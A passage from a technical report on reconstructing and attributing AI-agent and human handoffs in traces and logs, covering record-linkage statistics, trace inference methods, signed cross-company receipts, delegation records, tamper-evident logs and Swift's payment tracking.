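Waiting time is just as easy to misread. If the office is open from nine to five, 16 of the 19 hours between the draft and the approval fell outside working hours. The supervisor may have spent part of the other three hours checking the complaint with the warehouse. The traces contain neither the opening hours nor the supervisor's check, so a manager looking for delays sees 19 idle hours. The manager might then introduce automatic approval, which would save time but remove the only check on the amount.

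Software that reads traces can make a similar mistake. Some programs look for the chain of calls that determined how long a request took. Huye expects missing spans to make these programs fail or attribute the time to the wrong step, but had not yet measured how often this happens.

Fragments also distort any statistic that counts traces as cases. Suppose the agent handles 80 of 100 refunds alone, leaving one trace each, while the other 20 need people and leave five traces each. Firm A then has 180 traces. If five refunds were wrong, the true error rate is 5%, but a report that divides by the number of traces shows 2.8%. The 20 refunds that needed people account for 56% of the traces.

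The most serious error is blaming the wrong step. An investigator who asks why 4,800 euros left the account works backwards from the payment until the record ends. The last step they reach then looks like the origin of the mistake. The table uses the survival rates assumed earlier, 99% for software links and 50% for human ones.

| First missing link, going backwards | Step where the search ends | Share of cases | Tempting conclusion |
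|---|---|---|---|
| Approval to payment | The agent pays | 1% | The agent paid without permission |
| Draft to approval | The supervisor approves | 50% | The supervisor chose the amount |
| Ticket to draft | The agent drafts the refund | 0.5% | The agent made up the amount |
| Phone call to summary | The clerk types the summary | 25% | The clerk decided on a full refund alone |
| None of these | The clerk phones the warehouse | 25% | Depends on what the two people said |

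The events are the same in every row, and only the location of the break in the record changes. In half of the cases the supervisor would take the blame, because the link before the approval is the first weak one an investigator reaches when tracing back. The investigator can guard against this by checking whether the step where the trace stops had an earlier cause. Sometimes a span shows that it did by naming a parent that is missing from the store, but this does not happen after a restart.

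People's corrections are the easiest part of the work to lose from the record, because nobody complains about a mistake that a colleague caught. Suppose the supervisor reduces the refund to 1,200 euros, and Firm A stores only the final amount. The agent then appears to have proposed the right sum. If the agent gets 10 of 100 drafts wrong and supervisors correct 8, only 2 wrong payments remain. Firm A might conclude that the agent is 98% accurate and stop requiring approval. It would then make 10 wrong payments per 100 drafts instead of 2.

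### Questions and the links they need

Few people who look into the refund need the whole chain. The table lists four questions they are likely to ask, using the step numbers and assumed survival rates from the original example.

| Question | Links needed | Chance that all survive | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why was the refund slow? | The six from step 1 to step 7 | 12% | When people were working on it, and the opening hours |
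| Why did the agent propose 4,800 euros? | The four from step 1 to step 5 | 25% | What the warehouse worker said, and the text the model received |
| Who allowed the payment? | The two from step 5 to step 7 | 50% | The approval record, and a delegation record showing who gave the supervisor that authority |
| Who bears the loss? | The six from step 3 to step 9 | 12% | The contract with Firm B and the terms of the settlement |

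The last question concerns more than the claim and the settlement. According to the clerk's summary, the damage happened before loading. If that is right, Firm B didn't cause it, and Firm A probably had no claim against Firm B. Firm B's adjuster can't learn this from the claim request, because the phone call took place inside Firm A, two steps before the draft.

A shared identifier can shorten the path. If the claim carries ticket number 7301, an investigator at Firm A can go straight from the claim to the clerk's summary, skipping the links through the draft, the approval and the payment. Only the phone call and the adjuster's email would still depend on human links, and the chance of an answer would roughly double to 25%.

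An engineer might object that most questions are even more local than these, so the 6% chance of a complete chain hardly matters. For example, checking whether the payment service sent the money to the right account requires only that service's log and the approved instruction. Some evidence supports this objection. Most traces from Meta's ranking service were too shallow to lose anything, and in Alibaba's data from 2021, 58% of the holes were only one call long. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) locates many kinds of agent failure by examining one model call or tool call at a time.

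The same study also lists problems that appear only across several spans, such as redundant calls, departures from the plan and incomplete coverage of a task. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* argues that the outcome often depends on the quality and timing of handoffs between agents. The paper gives this as a reason for its design, not as a measured result, but the refund shows how it can happen.

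It can also be hard to tell in advance whether a question is local. An engineer who is asked why the agent proposed 4,800 euros can open the trace of step 5 and find that the ticket read "Full refund OK" and the policy allowed it. This answer is correct, but the trace contains no sign that the engineer should also ask about the phone call.

The objection is therefore strongest for routine engineering and weakest for disputes, where people usually ask why someone made a decision and who has to pay for it. Firm A could test the objection on its own records by listing the links that each of its last fifty disputed refunds depended on and counting how many survived.

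## Inferring the missing links afterwards

When work was handed over without an identifier, an investigator can compare the records on both sides and estimate which ones belong together. Suppose the supervisor at Firm A approved a refund at 09:10 on Tuesday, and the approval software stored the decision but no reference to the agent's draft. The investigator wants to know which draft the approval was for.

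### How many candidates the times leave

If similar events arrive at a rate r and the delay may be as long as W, there are about rW wrong candidates besides the right one. For example, if the agent drafts six refunds an hour, day and night, and supervisors take up to 19 hours to decide, 6 × 19 = 114 other drafts fit the timing of a given decision. An investigator who picked one of the 115 at random would be right 0.9% of the time.

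Software usually leaves far fewer candidates because it reacts faster. If a service receives 20 requests a second and makes its own call within 10 milliseconds, rW is 0.2, and most calls have one possible cause.

### Adding what the records contain

The Fellegi-Sunter method of record linkage, named after two statisticians, adds evidence from the contents of the records. For each field that both records contain, it uses two probabilities:

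- m is the chance that the field agrees if the two records belong together. It is below 1 because people mistype or change things.
- u is the chance that the field agrees if they don't belong together. It is above 0 because of coincidence.

Suppose m is 0.9 and u is 0.02 for the amount, and m is 0.95 and u is 0.001 for the order number. (These values are invented.)

| What agrees | Right drafts per approval | Wrong drafts per approval | Probability that an agreeing draft is right |
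|---|---|---|---|
| Only the times | 1 | 114 | 0.009 |
| Times and amount | 0.9 | 114 × 0.02 = 2.28 | 0.9 / 3.18 = 0.28 |
| Times, amount and order number | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 2.28 × 0.001 = 0.00228 | 0.997 |

The amount alone isn't enough to identify the right draft, because on average more than two wrong drafts have the same amount. Also matching on the order number rules out nearly all of them.

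The same calculation can be done with odds, which start at 1 to 114. Each field that agrees multiplies the odds by m/u, which is 45 for the amount and 950 for the order number. Each field that disagrees multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u), which is about 0.1 for the amount. If the supervisor cut the refund to 1,200 euros while approving it, the right draft would match on the order number but not on the amount, and its probability would be only 0.46.

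The 0.28 is an average over many approvals. An investigator who compares all 115 drafts can be more specific. If only one has the approved amount, its probability is 0.79, and if three do, each has a probability of 0.31.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the fields agree independently of each other, among both right and wrong pairs, and often they don't. A customer who complains twice about one order may cause two drafts with the same order number and amount. Suppose one wrong draft in 1,000 still shares the order number, but half of those also share the amount. The number of wrong drafts that agree on both fields then rises from 0.00228 to 0.057 per approval. The probability that a join is right falls from 0.997 to 0.94, which raises the chance of a false join from about 1 in 375 to 1 in 16.

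The calculation also assumes that the right draft is among the candidates. If clerks enter half of all refunds by hand, only half of the approvals have a draft, and the 0.28 falls to 0.16, while the 0.997 hardly changes.

Recent evidence from software shows that records often lack a link because there was nothing to link. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,088 calls in the services behind a large video platform, all of which appeared to have lost the request that caused them. Only 15.6% had actually lost it, while 53.3% either had no user request behind them or were separate on purpose. Most of the rest came from configuration problems or from the way the monitoring identified callers. A method that always picks the best candidate would have assigned false causes to many of these calls.

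### Tracing software from the outside

Companies often run software they can't change, so researchers have tried to trace it by watching the messages between programs. *Performance Debugging for Distributed Systems of Black Boxes* (Aguilera, Mogul and colleagues, 2003) proposed two ways to do this.

Their nesting algorithm needs calls that receive replies. If program A calls B, and B calls C before replying to A, then the call to C may be part of the work for A. When B is handling several calls at once, any of them could have caused the call to C. The algorithm therefore counts how often each delay between such calls occurs in the whole record, and favors a possible cause whose delay is common.

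The convolution algorithm also works for messages without replies. It treats the messages arriving at a program and the messages leaving it as two signals, and shifts one against the other in time. If many messages line up at a shift of 10 seconds, the program probably takes 10 seconds to pass messages on.

Aguilera and colleagues tested the convolution algorithm on one researcher's email. Each mail server that handles a message normally adds a header line with the sending server, the receiving server and the time. They took 81,044 of these lines from 11,683 emails, treated each as a separate record, and used the algorithm to recover the routes. The false-positive rate was 21% to 29%. When they ignored routes with fewer than 100 messages, it fell to zero except at a very coarse time resolution, and the algorithm missed none of the frequent routes.

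This result is of limited use to Firm A. The algorithm finds the usual routes but doesn't determine which route a particular email took, and Aguilera and colleagues say it can't be used to search for rare events. Mail servers also forward most messages immediately, whereas a person may answer after an hour or a weekend. *WAP5*, by Reynolds, Wiener and colleagues, later addressed the same problem for applications spread over wide-area networks.

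Ashok, Harsh and colleagues (2024), in *TraceWeaver*, tried to match individual requests instead. Their program works on one service at a time:

1. For each incoming request, it lists the outgoing calls that started after the request arrived and finished before the service replied. It also uses the order in which the service normally makes its calls, which it learns from tests.
2. It estimates the usual delay between a request and the call it causes.
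3. It scores each candidate by how likely its delay is.
4. It chooses the matches for a group of requests together, so that no call belongs to two requests and the total score is as high as possible.
5. It uses these matches to improve the estimated delays, and repeats the process.

Step 2 can measure the average delay without knowing which records match, because the average is the same however they are paired. Suppose the agent drafts refunds at 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00, and supervisors approve them at 11:30, 12:00 and 14:00. The average draft time is 10:00 and the average approval time is 12:30, so the average delay is two and a half hours under all six possible pairings. Only the spread around the average depends on the pairing, and TraceWeaver starts with a rough estimate of that spread.

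On test applications, TraceWeaver rebuilt 93% of traces correctly, compared with 70% for the best older method. In a preliminary test on Alibaba's production data, its accuracy was 80% to 99%. The data contained only 0.5% of the original requests, which made matching too easy, so the researchers moved the requests closer together in time until they overlapped. Accuracy fell as the overlap grew.

In one of the tests, 125 requests arrived per second and each took between 40 and 225 milliseconds. By the rW formula, roughly 5 to 28 others arrived while each was in progress, far fewer than Firm A's 114. TraceWeaver also assumes that a service replies only after all its own calls have finished, which gives every match a latest possible time. The agent's run on Monday ends long before the approval on Tuesday, so the end of the run can't provide that limit.

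Some other methods assume that a thread finishes one request before it starts the next. In Ashok and colleagues' tests, this approach was about 80% accurate under light load, but its accuracy fell quickly as load increased. *FlowScope* also reports that current methods often distort traces when programs handle work concurrently. *CrossTrace* (2025) is another attempt to match spans across threads as well as services.

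### Sorting events into cases

Process mining reconstructs how a business process runs from its event logs. For each event, the log normally has to record what happened, when, and which case the event belongs to. According to *Uncertain Case Identifiers in Process Mining* (2022), assigning events to cases without an identifier is a long-standing challenge for the field.

Bayomie, Di Ciccio and Mendling (2022), in *Event-Case Correlation for Process Mining using Probabilistic Optimization*, start with a provisional assignment and repeatedly move events from one case to another. Their program keeps changes that improve the result. It sometimes accepts a worse one too, so that it doesn't get stuck, but does so less often as it goes on. It has three aims, in order of priority:

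- The cases should fit a model of the process, such as "draft, approve, pay".
- They should obey rules about the data, for example that the same person carries out two particular steps.
- The same activity should take a similar time in every case.

In one test, the researchers removed the case identifiers from four real logs with between 902 and 21,861 cases and checked how well the program restored them. Adding data rules raised the score for completely correct cases by about 28% on average, and by 46% in the log with the most rules. Three deliberately false rules lowered this score by only about 5%. With ten rules, the program took 13 hours to process the largest log, compared with 8.6 hours without any.

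Larger and busier logs were harder. When the number of simulated cases rose from 100 to 1,000, the score for completely correct cases fell by about 19%. A looser score, which compares only the sequences of activities that occur in the two logs, fell by about 4%.

The gap between these scores matters to anyone investigating a single refund. Bayomie and colleagues give an example with three cases of three events each. The reconstructed log contains the same activity sequences as the original, so it scores perfectly on the looser measure, but none of its cases is correct. At Firm A, such a reconstruction could show that refunds usually go from draft to approval to payment while attributing every payment to the wrong supervisor.

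The results on real logs are probably also better than a firm would get in practice. The researchers derived the process models from the original logs, which still had their identifiers, and found the data rules by inspecting those logs. A firm that never had identifiers would have to get the models and the rules from its staff.

Researchers have applied similar methods to records from several companies. Bayomie and colleagues describe EDIminer, which builds event logs from electronic data interchange messages, the standardised orders and invoices that companies' systems send each other. Users have to supply the rules that sort the messages into cases. The method works only for messages of this kind, so it wouldn't cover Firm B's settlement email.

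For emails and notes, software first has to turn the text into events. *Automated Event Log Generation from Unstructured Text Using Finetuned LLMs* (2026) uses specially trained language models for this step. The events then need sorting. *ExOAR* (2025) points out that existing methods misclassify or discard events when cases overlap, and assume the user already knows what counts as a case. In the refund example, the case could be the complaint, the order, the delivery or the claim, and one phone call may concern all four. *ExOAR* suggests that language models could help recognise such objects in text.

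Some methods for office automation instead divide a log wherever a distinctive first or last event occurs. When a clerk switches between four open tickets, the log has no such boundaries.

### Matching tickets to code changes

When a developer fixes a bug without typing its number into the commit message, a program looking for the missing link has to compare the times, people and text in the commit and the bug report.

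If a project fixes 50 bugs a week and the program allows seven days between the commit and the bug report's closure, about 50 wrong candidates remain. Checking whether the same person submitted the change and closed the report may remove most of them, unless one person fixes many bugs.

Bug reports and commit messages often have few words in common, because users describe symptoms and developers describe causes. A report might read "page freezes when I save", and the commit message for the fix "release lock after timeout". A program that counts shared words would miss this link. A language model may match the two because a lock can freeze a page, but other changes could also explain the freeze. Matching by meaning therefore raises m, the chance of accepting a right pair, but it can also raise u, the chance of accepting a wrong one.

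Suppose word matching accepts 30% of right pairs and 0.1% of wrong ones, while a language model accepts 90% and 1%. Against 50 wrong candidates:

| Method | Right links found per commit | Wrong links found per commit | Share of links that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.3 | 0.05 | 86% |
| Language model | 0.9 | 0.5 | 64% |

In this invented example, the language model finds three times as many correct links but ten times as many incorrect ones. The better method depends on whether someone will check the results.

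A program that infers missing links can be trained and tested on the links that developers typed, but Bird and colleagues found that such links are often unrepresentative. A good score on them therefore doesn't show that the program can find the missing ones. A fairer test would use links that an expert has reconstructed by hand, as the Apache developer did for Bachmann and colleagues.

### Wrong clocks, batches and unrecorded calls

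In the earlier phone example, the warehouse's computer recorded three look-ups between 10:51 and 10:57, while the clerk was on the phone. If that computer's clock was eight minutes slow, those look-ups took place between 10:59 and 11:05, after the call had ended, and all three of the investigator's candidates would be wrong. Allowing for an error of eight minutes in either direction widens the period from 6 minutes to 22, which would contain 11 look-ups at the same rate of work.

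Aguilera and colleagues measured a similar effect. Their nesting algorithm missed few paths when the clock error was smaller than the allowed tolerance plus the real delay between messages, but did badly when the error was larger. Losing less than about 1% of the messages did not affect its results.

Batch approvals cause a different kind of error. If the supervisor selects ten drafts and approves them with one click, a method that assigns one source to every approval will link the approval to only one draft and leave out the other nine. An investigator can allow several sources, but ten candidate drafts then give 1,023 possible combinations instead of ten. Storing a list of the selected drafts at the time of the click would avoid the problem.

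An unrecorded conversation can't be a candidate. The clerk may have learned about the damage from a driver in the corridor and never asked the warehouse worker. The three look-ups would still be in the log, and one of them might match the ticket on delivery number and time. The calculation could then give that look-up a high probability because the real source isn't among the candidates.

### Why a plausible story is not a join

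An investigator could also give all the records to a language model and ask what happened. The model might write that the warehouse worker looked up delivery D-5512 at 10:53, found a photo of the damage and told the clerk, who then approved a full refund in the ticket. All the times and numbers in this account may be correct, but the records don't show that the lookup belonged to this call, that the worker found a photo, or what the worker said.

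Evidence for a join has to favour one pair of records over its rivals. If the model could write an equally convincing account around the look-up at 10:55, then a convincing account around the look-up at 10:53 is no evidence for that join. In Fellegi-Sunter terms, m equals u and the odds don't change. The investigator can test this by giving the model each candidate in turn, including one known to be wrong, and comparing the accounts.

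A model's judgment of whether two records match is easier to evaluate than a story about how they are connected. But a model with high accuracy per pair can still produce mostly false joins. Suppose it accepts 95% of right pairs and 5% of wrong ones. If each approval has one right draft and 114 wrong ones, the model accepts an average of 0.95 right drafts and 5.7 wrong ones, so only one in seven of its matches is right.

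Language models are more useful for narrower tasks whose results someone can check. A model could find an order number in a rambling email and quote the sentence that contains it. A person or an ordinary program can then confirm that the sentence is in the email and compare the number with the ticket. The model could also suggest look-ups or emails that the investigator hadn't considered.

*Backstitch* similarly separates suggestions from evidence. It uses an AI agent to find and repair places where software loses trace context. Before accepting that a call belongs to a request, the system replays the requests and compares the result with an idle service. It repeats the replay after a repair. Among 240 repaired calls, the rate of broken links fell from 90.46% to 4.69%.

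Firm A could replay the agent's software in this way, but not the clerk's phone call. The closest equivalent for the call is to ask the clerk and the warehouse worker about it separately.

### Reporting an inferred link

A useful report gives the rivals as well as the winner. Suppose three drafts have the approved amount and the approval record contains no order number. The entry for the draft in the refund example could look like this:

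| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Records | Draft on Monday at 14:10, approval on Tuesday at 09:10 |
| Type of link | Inferred. No shared identifier |
| Evidence | The amount agrees, and the delay is within 19 hours |
| Probability | 0.31 |
| Rivals | Two other drafts with the same amount, at 0.31 each, and 112 more at 0.08 together |
| Assumptions | Every approval has one draft, and every delay up to 19 hours is equally likely |
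| Method | Fellegi-Sunter, with the values of m and u and the sample they came from |

If the report gave only the draft at 14:10, a reader might take it as the answer. A reader who also sees the list of rivals can tell that the order number is the next thing to look for.

TraceWeaver offers a model for such reports. It can list up to five ranked candidates instead of one, and the right match was on the list more often than it was ranked first. It also calculates a confidence score for each service, based on how many requests received their first-choice match. On Alibaba's data, this score had a correlation of 0.89 with actual accuracy. Firm A could use a similar score to decide which handoffs most need a proper identifier.

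Firm A should store inferred links separately from recorded ones, for example as span links with an attribute for their probability. If software filled in the missing parent identifier instead, later readers would mistake the guess for a recorded link. Errors also accumulate along a chain. If an account depends on four independent links, each with a 0.9 probability of being right, the whole account has a 0.66 probability of being right.

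How certain a link has to be depends on its use. Ashok and colleagues simulated a comparison of two versions of a service, where they could measure user satisfaction only for whole requests. With traces that were 90% accurate, they could detect the difference by sending 2% of requests to the new version, compared with about 20% without traces. The wrong matches did little harm because the result depended on many requests. But if Firm A wants to hold one supervisor responsible for one payment, a 10% chance of naming the wrong person is hard to accept.

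The firm can check its probabilities on refunds whose links it already knows. It hides the identifiers, runs the method and compares the results with the known links. Of the links given a probability of about 0.9, roughly nine in ten should be right. But refunds with missing links may be more complicated than those with complete records, so the firm should also reconstruct a few dozen of them by hand, while the people involved still remember them.

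## Joining the records of several companies

Firm A can use statistics to link two of its own records, but it can't read Firm B's. If the two firms dispute the damage claim, each has a log of only its own side. They can fix this without merging the logs. When work passes between them, each firm can record matching evidence in its own log and keep the rest private.

### Broken attribution chains

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "broken attribution chain", in which agents from different organisations interact and nobody can afterwards join the records that would explain what happened. The Gradient Institute prepared the report for Australia's AI Safety Institute. It analyses risks and remedies but doesn't test the remedies.

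Even within one organisation, investigators have to find out which agent caused an outcome and who authorised that agent. The cause may be unclear because the record has gaps, because the decisive step is hard to identify, or because there was no decisive step and the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. It may also be unclear who authorised the agent, because several people share a login or because the agent works for several people and the log doesn't show who set the task. Better records solve most of these problems, and a single organisation can decide to keep them. It can give every running copy of an agent its own identifier, tie that identifier to a named owner, and log each handoff.

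Firm A can't order Firm B to do the same. For organisations that work under common rules, Reid and colleagues list three foundations:

- **Shared identity.** Any participant can check an agent's identifier and find out which organisation answers for it.
- **A tamper-evident log.** Participants can verify that nobody has altered the log.
- **Signed segments.** Each participant signs the record of what its own agents did in its own systems.

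If the companies don't share a way to identify agents, the joined record may end at an agent whose owner can't be identified. A company could also deny that a damaging extract came from its log if the log isn't signed.

### A handoff receipt for the damage claim

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Firm A and Firm B could exchange public keys when they make their contract, then sign a receipt for every piece of work that passes between them. Reid and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which both sides' agents issue a structured acknowledgement of the terms before either side commits to a transaction.

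For the claim in step 8, the receipt could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Receipt number | 187, in a sequence that the two firms use only with each other |
| Sender and receiver | Firm A's claims agent, Firm B's claims service |
| Content | A claim of 4,800 euros for delivery D-5512, with a hash of the full claim and its photos |
| Firm A's references | The trace identifier sent with the request, and the number of the delegation that allows the agent to file claims |
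| Firm B's references | Its claim number and the time of arrival |
| Signatures | Firm A's over its own entries, and Firm B's over the whole receipt |

The two firms would then proceed as follows:

1. Firm A's software fills in its fields, signs them and sends the receipt with the claim.
2. Firm B's software checks the signature and recalculates the hash of the claim. If both are correct, it adds its own references, signs the whole receipt and returns it.
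3. Each firm calculates the hash of the receipt with both signatures and writes it into its log.
4. In step 9, the adjuster settles the claim by email for, say, 3,000 euros and enters the settlement in the claims software. The software issues a new receipt with the amount, the email's `Message-ID` and the hash of the claim receipt. Firm A countersigns it.

The hash in the settlement receipt links step 9 to step 8, even though a person wrote the email and it carried no trace context. But the link depends on the adjuster entering the settlement.

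Two months later, an investigator asks both firms for their copies of receipt 187 and the matching log entries. Neither firm has to show the rest of its log.

| Firm A has | Firm B has | What the investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The receipt with both signatures | The same receipt, with the same hash in its log | Both firms committed to the same handoff |
| The receipt with both signatures | Nothing | Firm B signed for the claim, so its records are incomplete |
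| The receipt with only its own signature | The receipt with both signatures | The claim arrived, but Firm B's answer got lost or Firm A didn't keep it |
| The receipt with only its own signature | Nothing | The claim may never have arrived, or Firm B didn't sign |
| A receipt for 4,800 euros with both signatures | A receipt for 2,800 euros with both signatures | Both firms signed two versions, and someone has to explain why |

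### What two signatures prove

Matching receipts prove that both firms committed to this record, so Firm B can't deny receiving a claim for 4,800 euros, and Firm A can't say it asked for less.

The signed records don't prove that the claim was justified. Reid and colleagues point out that a signed record doesn't prove that an action happened, only that the signer vouched for the record's accuracy. If the damage occurred before loading, as the clerk's summary indicates, both firms correctly signed for a claim that Firm A should not have made.

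Matching logs do not prove that the record is complete. Suppose Firm A's supervisor phones the adjuster and the two agree on 3,000 euros before anyone has looked at the photos. The call produces no receipt, so both logs still match. Numbering the receipts helps a little, because an investigator who finds 186 and 188 knows to ask for 187, but it doesn't reveal a handoff that never had a receipt.

The firms may also have signed records that use the same words with different meanings. For example, "amount" might include tax in Firm A's records but not in Firm B's. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that participants agree in advance on what their key terms mean.

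Finally, a valid signature doesn't show that the agent had permission to make the deal. In one of the report's examples, a company mistakenly sets its purchasing agent's spending limit at 20,000 dollars, then lowers it to 10,000 during the negotiations. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit, and the receipt would still carry two valid signatures.

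### Who gave the agent its authority

To determine whether the agent had permission, an investigator needs a delegation record, which shows who gave whom authority to act. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) treats this record as separate from the trace, because a trace can contain every call without showing which calls a particular delegation covered.

Suppose Firm A's head of logistics allows the agent to file claims of up to 5,000 euros each with Firm B until the end of the year. If the agent files 300 claims, this one delegation leads to 300 traces. A single trace can also contain actions under different delegations. In the refund example, steps 7 and 8 belong to one run, but the agent pays the customer under the supervisor's approval of that payment and files the claim under its standing permission.

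The two records therefore serve different purposes. If the limit should have been 500 euros, Firm A has to find everything the agent did under that permission. A search by trace identifier finds only one run, so the firm has to search by delegation identifier. Sharma and Shah propose sending delegation identifiers along with the trace context and recording each delegation's scope, expiry date and parent delegation. In their design, an agent may pass on only as much authority as it has. The paper proposes an architecture and reports no measurements.

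Delegations can also continue beyond the second company. When Firm B's claims agent asks a repair shop's agent for a quote, it may be unclear whether the shop acts with Firm A's authority, Firm B's or neither. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, calls this the problem of transitive delegation. It can arise without an attacker, for example when someone sets up the agents carelessly. In this case, the shop should be able to quote Firm B a price but not commit Firm A to anything, and the delegation record should show that limit.

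Several recent designs put such limits into a signed token that travels with the task. Tallam reports that one of them, by Prakash, lets each agent in the chain add entries but not remove any. Checking a token took 0.049 milliseconds, and the system rejected all 600 attacks its developer tried.

Withdrawing authority is harder. If a token stays valid for 60 seconds and an agent acts ten times a second, it can take up to 600 actions after its owner withdraws permission. Parakhin's design, also in the survey, limits the number of actions instead of the time. A token that needs renewal after five actions allows at most five more, however fast the agent works. The delegation record should contain both the time Firm A withdrew permission and the time Firm B learned of it. Otherwise, an investigator can't tell whether Firm B should have refused the claim.

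### Logs that the other firm can check

Signatures protect the receipts, but each firm could still rewrite the rest of its log before showing it to anyone. The usual protection is a hash chain, in which every entry includes the hash of the one before it. If Firm B changes an old entry, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

A hash chain doesn't protect the last entry in a log, because no entry follows it. *Agent Flight Recorder* tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten places. The hash chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed the change to the last entry. It also missed all the forks, in which a firm keeps two versions of its log and shows them to different people. The chain didn't expose these because each version is internally consistent.

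To rule this out, a firm has to deposit a recent hash somewhere it can't change it later. *Agent Flight Recorder* compares several ways to do so:

| Method | Who has to be trusted | What the firms must agree on beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| No deposit | The firm that keeps the log | Nothing, but the log can't settle a dispute |
| Signed summaries of the log | The holder of the signing key | Whose signatures count |
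| A public transparency log, to which anyone can see additions | The log's operator | Which log to use |
| A timestamping service | The service's operator | Which service to use |
| A public blockchain | Nobody in particular, as long as the chain keeps running | Nothing about where to deposit the hashes |

The design itself uses a blockchain. It combines 100 entries into one hash by a method called a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value M remains. For each new group t, it publishes

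R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t − 1)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one value follows the other. Each published value thus depends on all earlier groups. To prove that one entry belongs to a group, a firm needs to show that entry and about seven further hashes, not the other 99 entries.

With the groups in place, the test detected edits, deletions and reordering at all ten positions. Once the hashes were also on the blockchain, it detected every fork. At one entry per second, a firm would publish a hash every 100 seconds, and an intruder could alter only the entries made since the last hash. The projected price on a low-cost blockchain was 2.30 dollars per 100,000 entries.

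Firm A and Firm B probably don't need a blockchain, since they already have a contract and deal with each other regularly. They could add the latest hash from each firm's log to every receipt. Each firm would then hold a series of checkpoints for the other's log, and if Firm B rewrote anything older than the last receipt, Firm A could prove it. If they exchanged 200 receipts in an eight-hour day, they would get a new checkpoint about every two and a half minutes. *Agent Flight Recorder* itself says simpler methods may be better for two parties who have agreed on an auditor.

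### Three designs from 2026

*Agent Flight Recorder* comes closest to the receipts described here. When Firm A's agent gives a task to Firm B's, Firm B's agent logs the hash of the entry in Firm A's log that records the request. The design also calls for a signed token that specifies how much authority Firm A's agent passed on. But the hash only identifies the entry, and Firm A still has to hand it over.

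*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) concentrates on identity. Each firm issues certificates to its own agents, and the firms exchange only the public keys needed to check them. A firm can certify only its own agents, so a thief who stole Firm B's key couldn't create a false agent of Firm A. The receiving firm can also check whether the calling agent runs the model, tools and instructions that its owner approved, but this check relies on a report from the caller's own computer.

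*The Two-Ledger Model* (Acharya, 2026) describes a way to calculate what an order costs a company in AI services without the provider's cooperation. The company's own records show which order each model call was for, and the provider's bill shows the price, but the provider never receives the order number. The design assigns calls to orders by trace context where it exists, then by identifiers in agent messages, then by order or case numbers, and finally by statistical matching. It stores the method used for each match and the level of confidence in it.

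| | *Agent Flight Recorder* | Nguyen and Husain | Acharya |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the companies share | Hashes, signed tokens and individual log entries on request | Public keys, certificates and reports on the agents' configuration | Only the provider's normal bill |
| Who has to be trusted | Each firm to record everything, and the blockchain to keep running | Each firm's certificate issuer and computers | The company's own records and the bill |
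| Test | Artificial logs of up to 10,000 entries, plus 38 entries from a real coding agent | 14 kinds of attack on two simulated organisations | 20,000 artificial transactions with 109,792 model calls |
| Main result | Exposed all tampering the researchers tried, at about 48 millionths of a second per entry | Share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84% | Assigned over 99% of costs even without trace context, but 4.4% of spending to the wrong transaction |
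| Use between real companies | None reported. A prototype exists | None reported. A simulation and an open-source package exist | None reported. Acharya calls a field pilot the next step |

These results provide little evidence about whether an investigator could join two companies' logs. Nguyen and Husain measured how many attacks their system blocked, not how well anyone could reconstruct events afterwards. Their 84% also includes some values they inferred. For the 11 attacks they measured throughout, the share blocked rose from 40% to 80%. All the simulated organisations wrote to one shared log, so there were no separate logs to join, and the log didn't record who had delegated what to whom.

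*Agent Flight Recorder* simulated a dispute between two organisations. Even the plain logs contained the answer, but the blockchain let an outsider check it without trusting either side. The design can't detect an action that bypassed the recorder.

Acharya offers a partial remedy for that gap, which is to compare the bill with the company's own records. If the bill shows more usage, some calls went unrecorded. In the simulation, unrecorded calls made up as much as 6.56% of the bill, and the method found 6.33%. Firm A and Firm B could compare their receipts with a monthly statement in the same way. If Firm B lists 215 claims and the firms have only 212 receipts, three claims took another route. The comparison wouldn't reveal a phone call, because neither firm counts those.

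Shared order and case numbers also mattered in the simulation. With trace context on 40% of the calls, removing the data feeds that supply these numbers raised the share of misassigned spending from 2.6% to 14.2%. Accepting only very confident matches eliminated the errors but left 15.6% of spending unassigned. Acharya also describes a signed token that would travel between companies and make such matching unnecessary, but the simulation didn't include it.

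### How banks track a payment

Companies already share an identifier on a large scale in cross-border payments. A payment from Germany to Kenya may pass through several banks, and each used to rely on its own reference number. To find a missing payment, staff had to ask one bank after another. Swift, a cooperative whose network carries payment messages between more than 11,000 institutions, introduced a common reference in 2017 for banks that joined its new tracking service. In November 2018 it made the reference mandatory for the main types of payment message, even for banks that had not joined.

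The unique end-to-end transaction reference, or UETR, has 32 hexadecimal digits, nearly all of them random. The side that starts the payment generates it, and every later bank has to pass it on unchanged in a field reserved for it. For some payments, the instructions go directly to the recipient's bank while the money goes through other banks. The messages on both routes carry the same UETR, so the recipient's bank can match them.

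Banks report a payment's progress to the Tracker, a central database run by Swift. It can show which bank has the payment, when it arrived there and any deducted fees that banks have reported. Since November 2020, Swift has required the recipient's bank to confirm that it has credited the customer or rejected the payment.

The Tracker doesn't show why a payment was made or who approved it inside the paying company. A bank may report that it is holding a payment without disclosing what made it suspicious. When a payment leaves Swift's network for a domestic payment system, the Tracker shows its progress there only if a bank reports it. For the refund, the Tracker could show that 4,800 euros reached a customer abroad, but not that an agent had taken the amount from two typed lines.

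### Could the same arrangement work for AI-involved work?

Swift's system works because a central operator runs the network, the operator can make the reference mandatory, and the data has few fields. AI-involved work meets these conditions only in places:

| Condition | Payments over Swift | Claims between Firm A and Firm B | Agents that meet on the open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central operator | Yes | Only if both use the same freight platform | No |
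| Mandate | Yes, through Swift's rules | Possible, through the contract | No |
| Few data fields | Yes | Yes for a receipt, no for the work behind it | Possible, but nobody can set the format |

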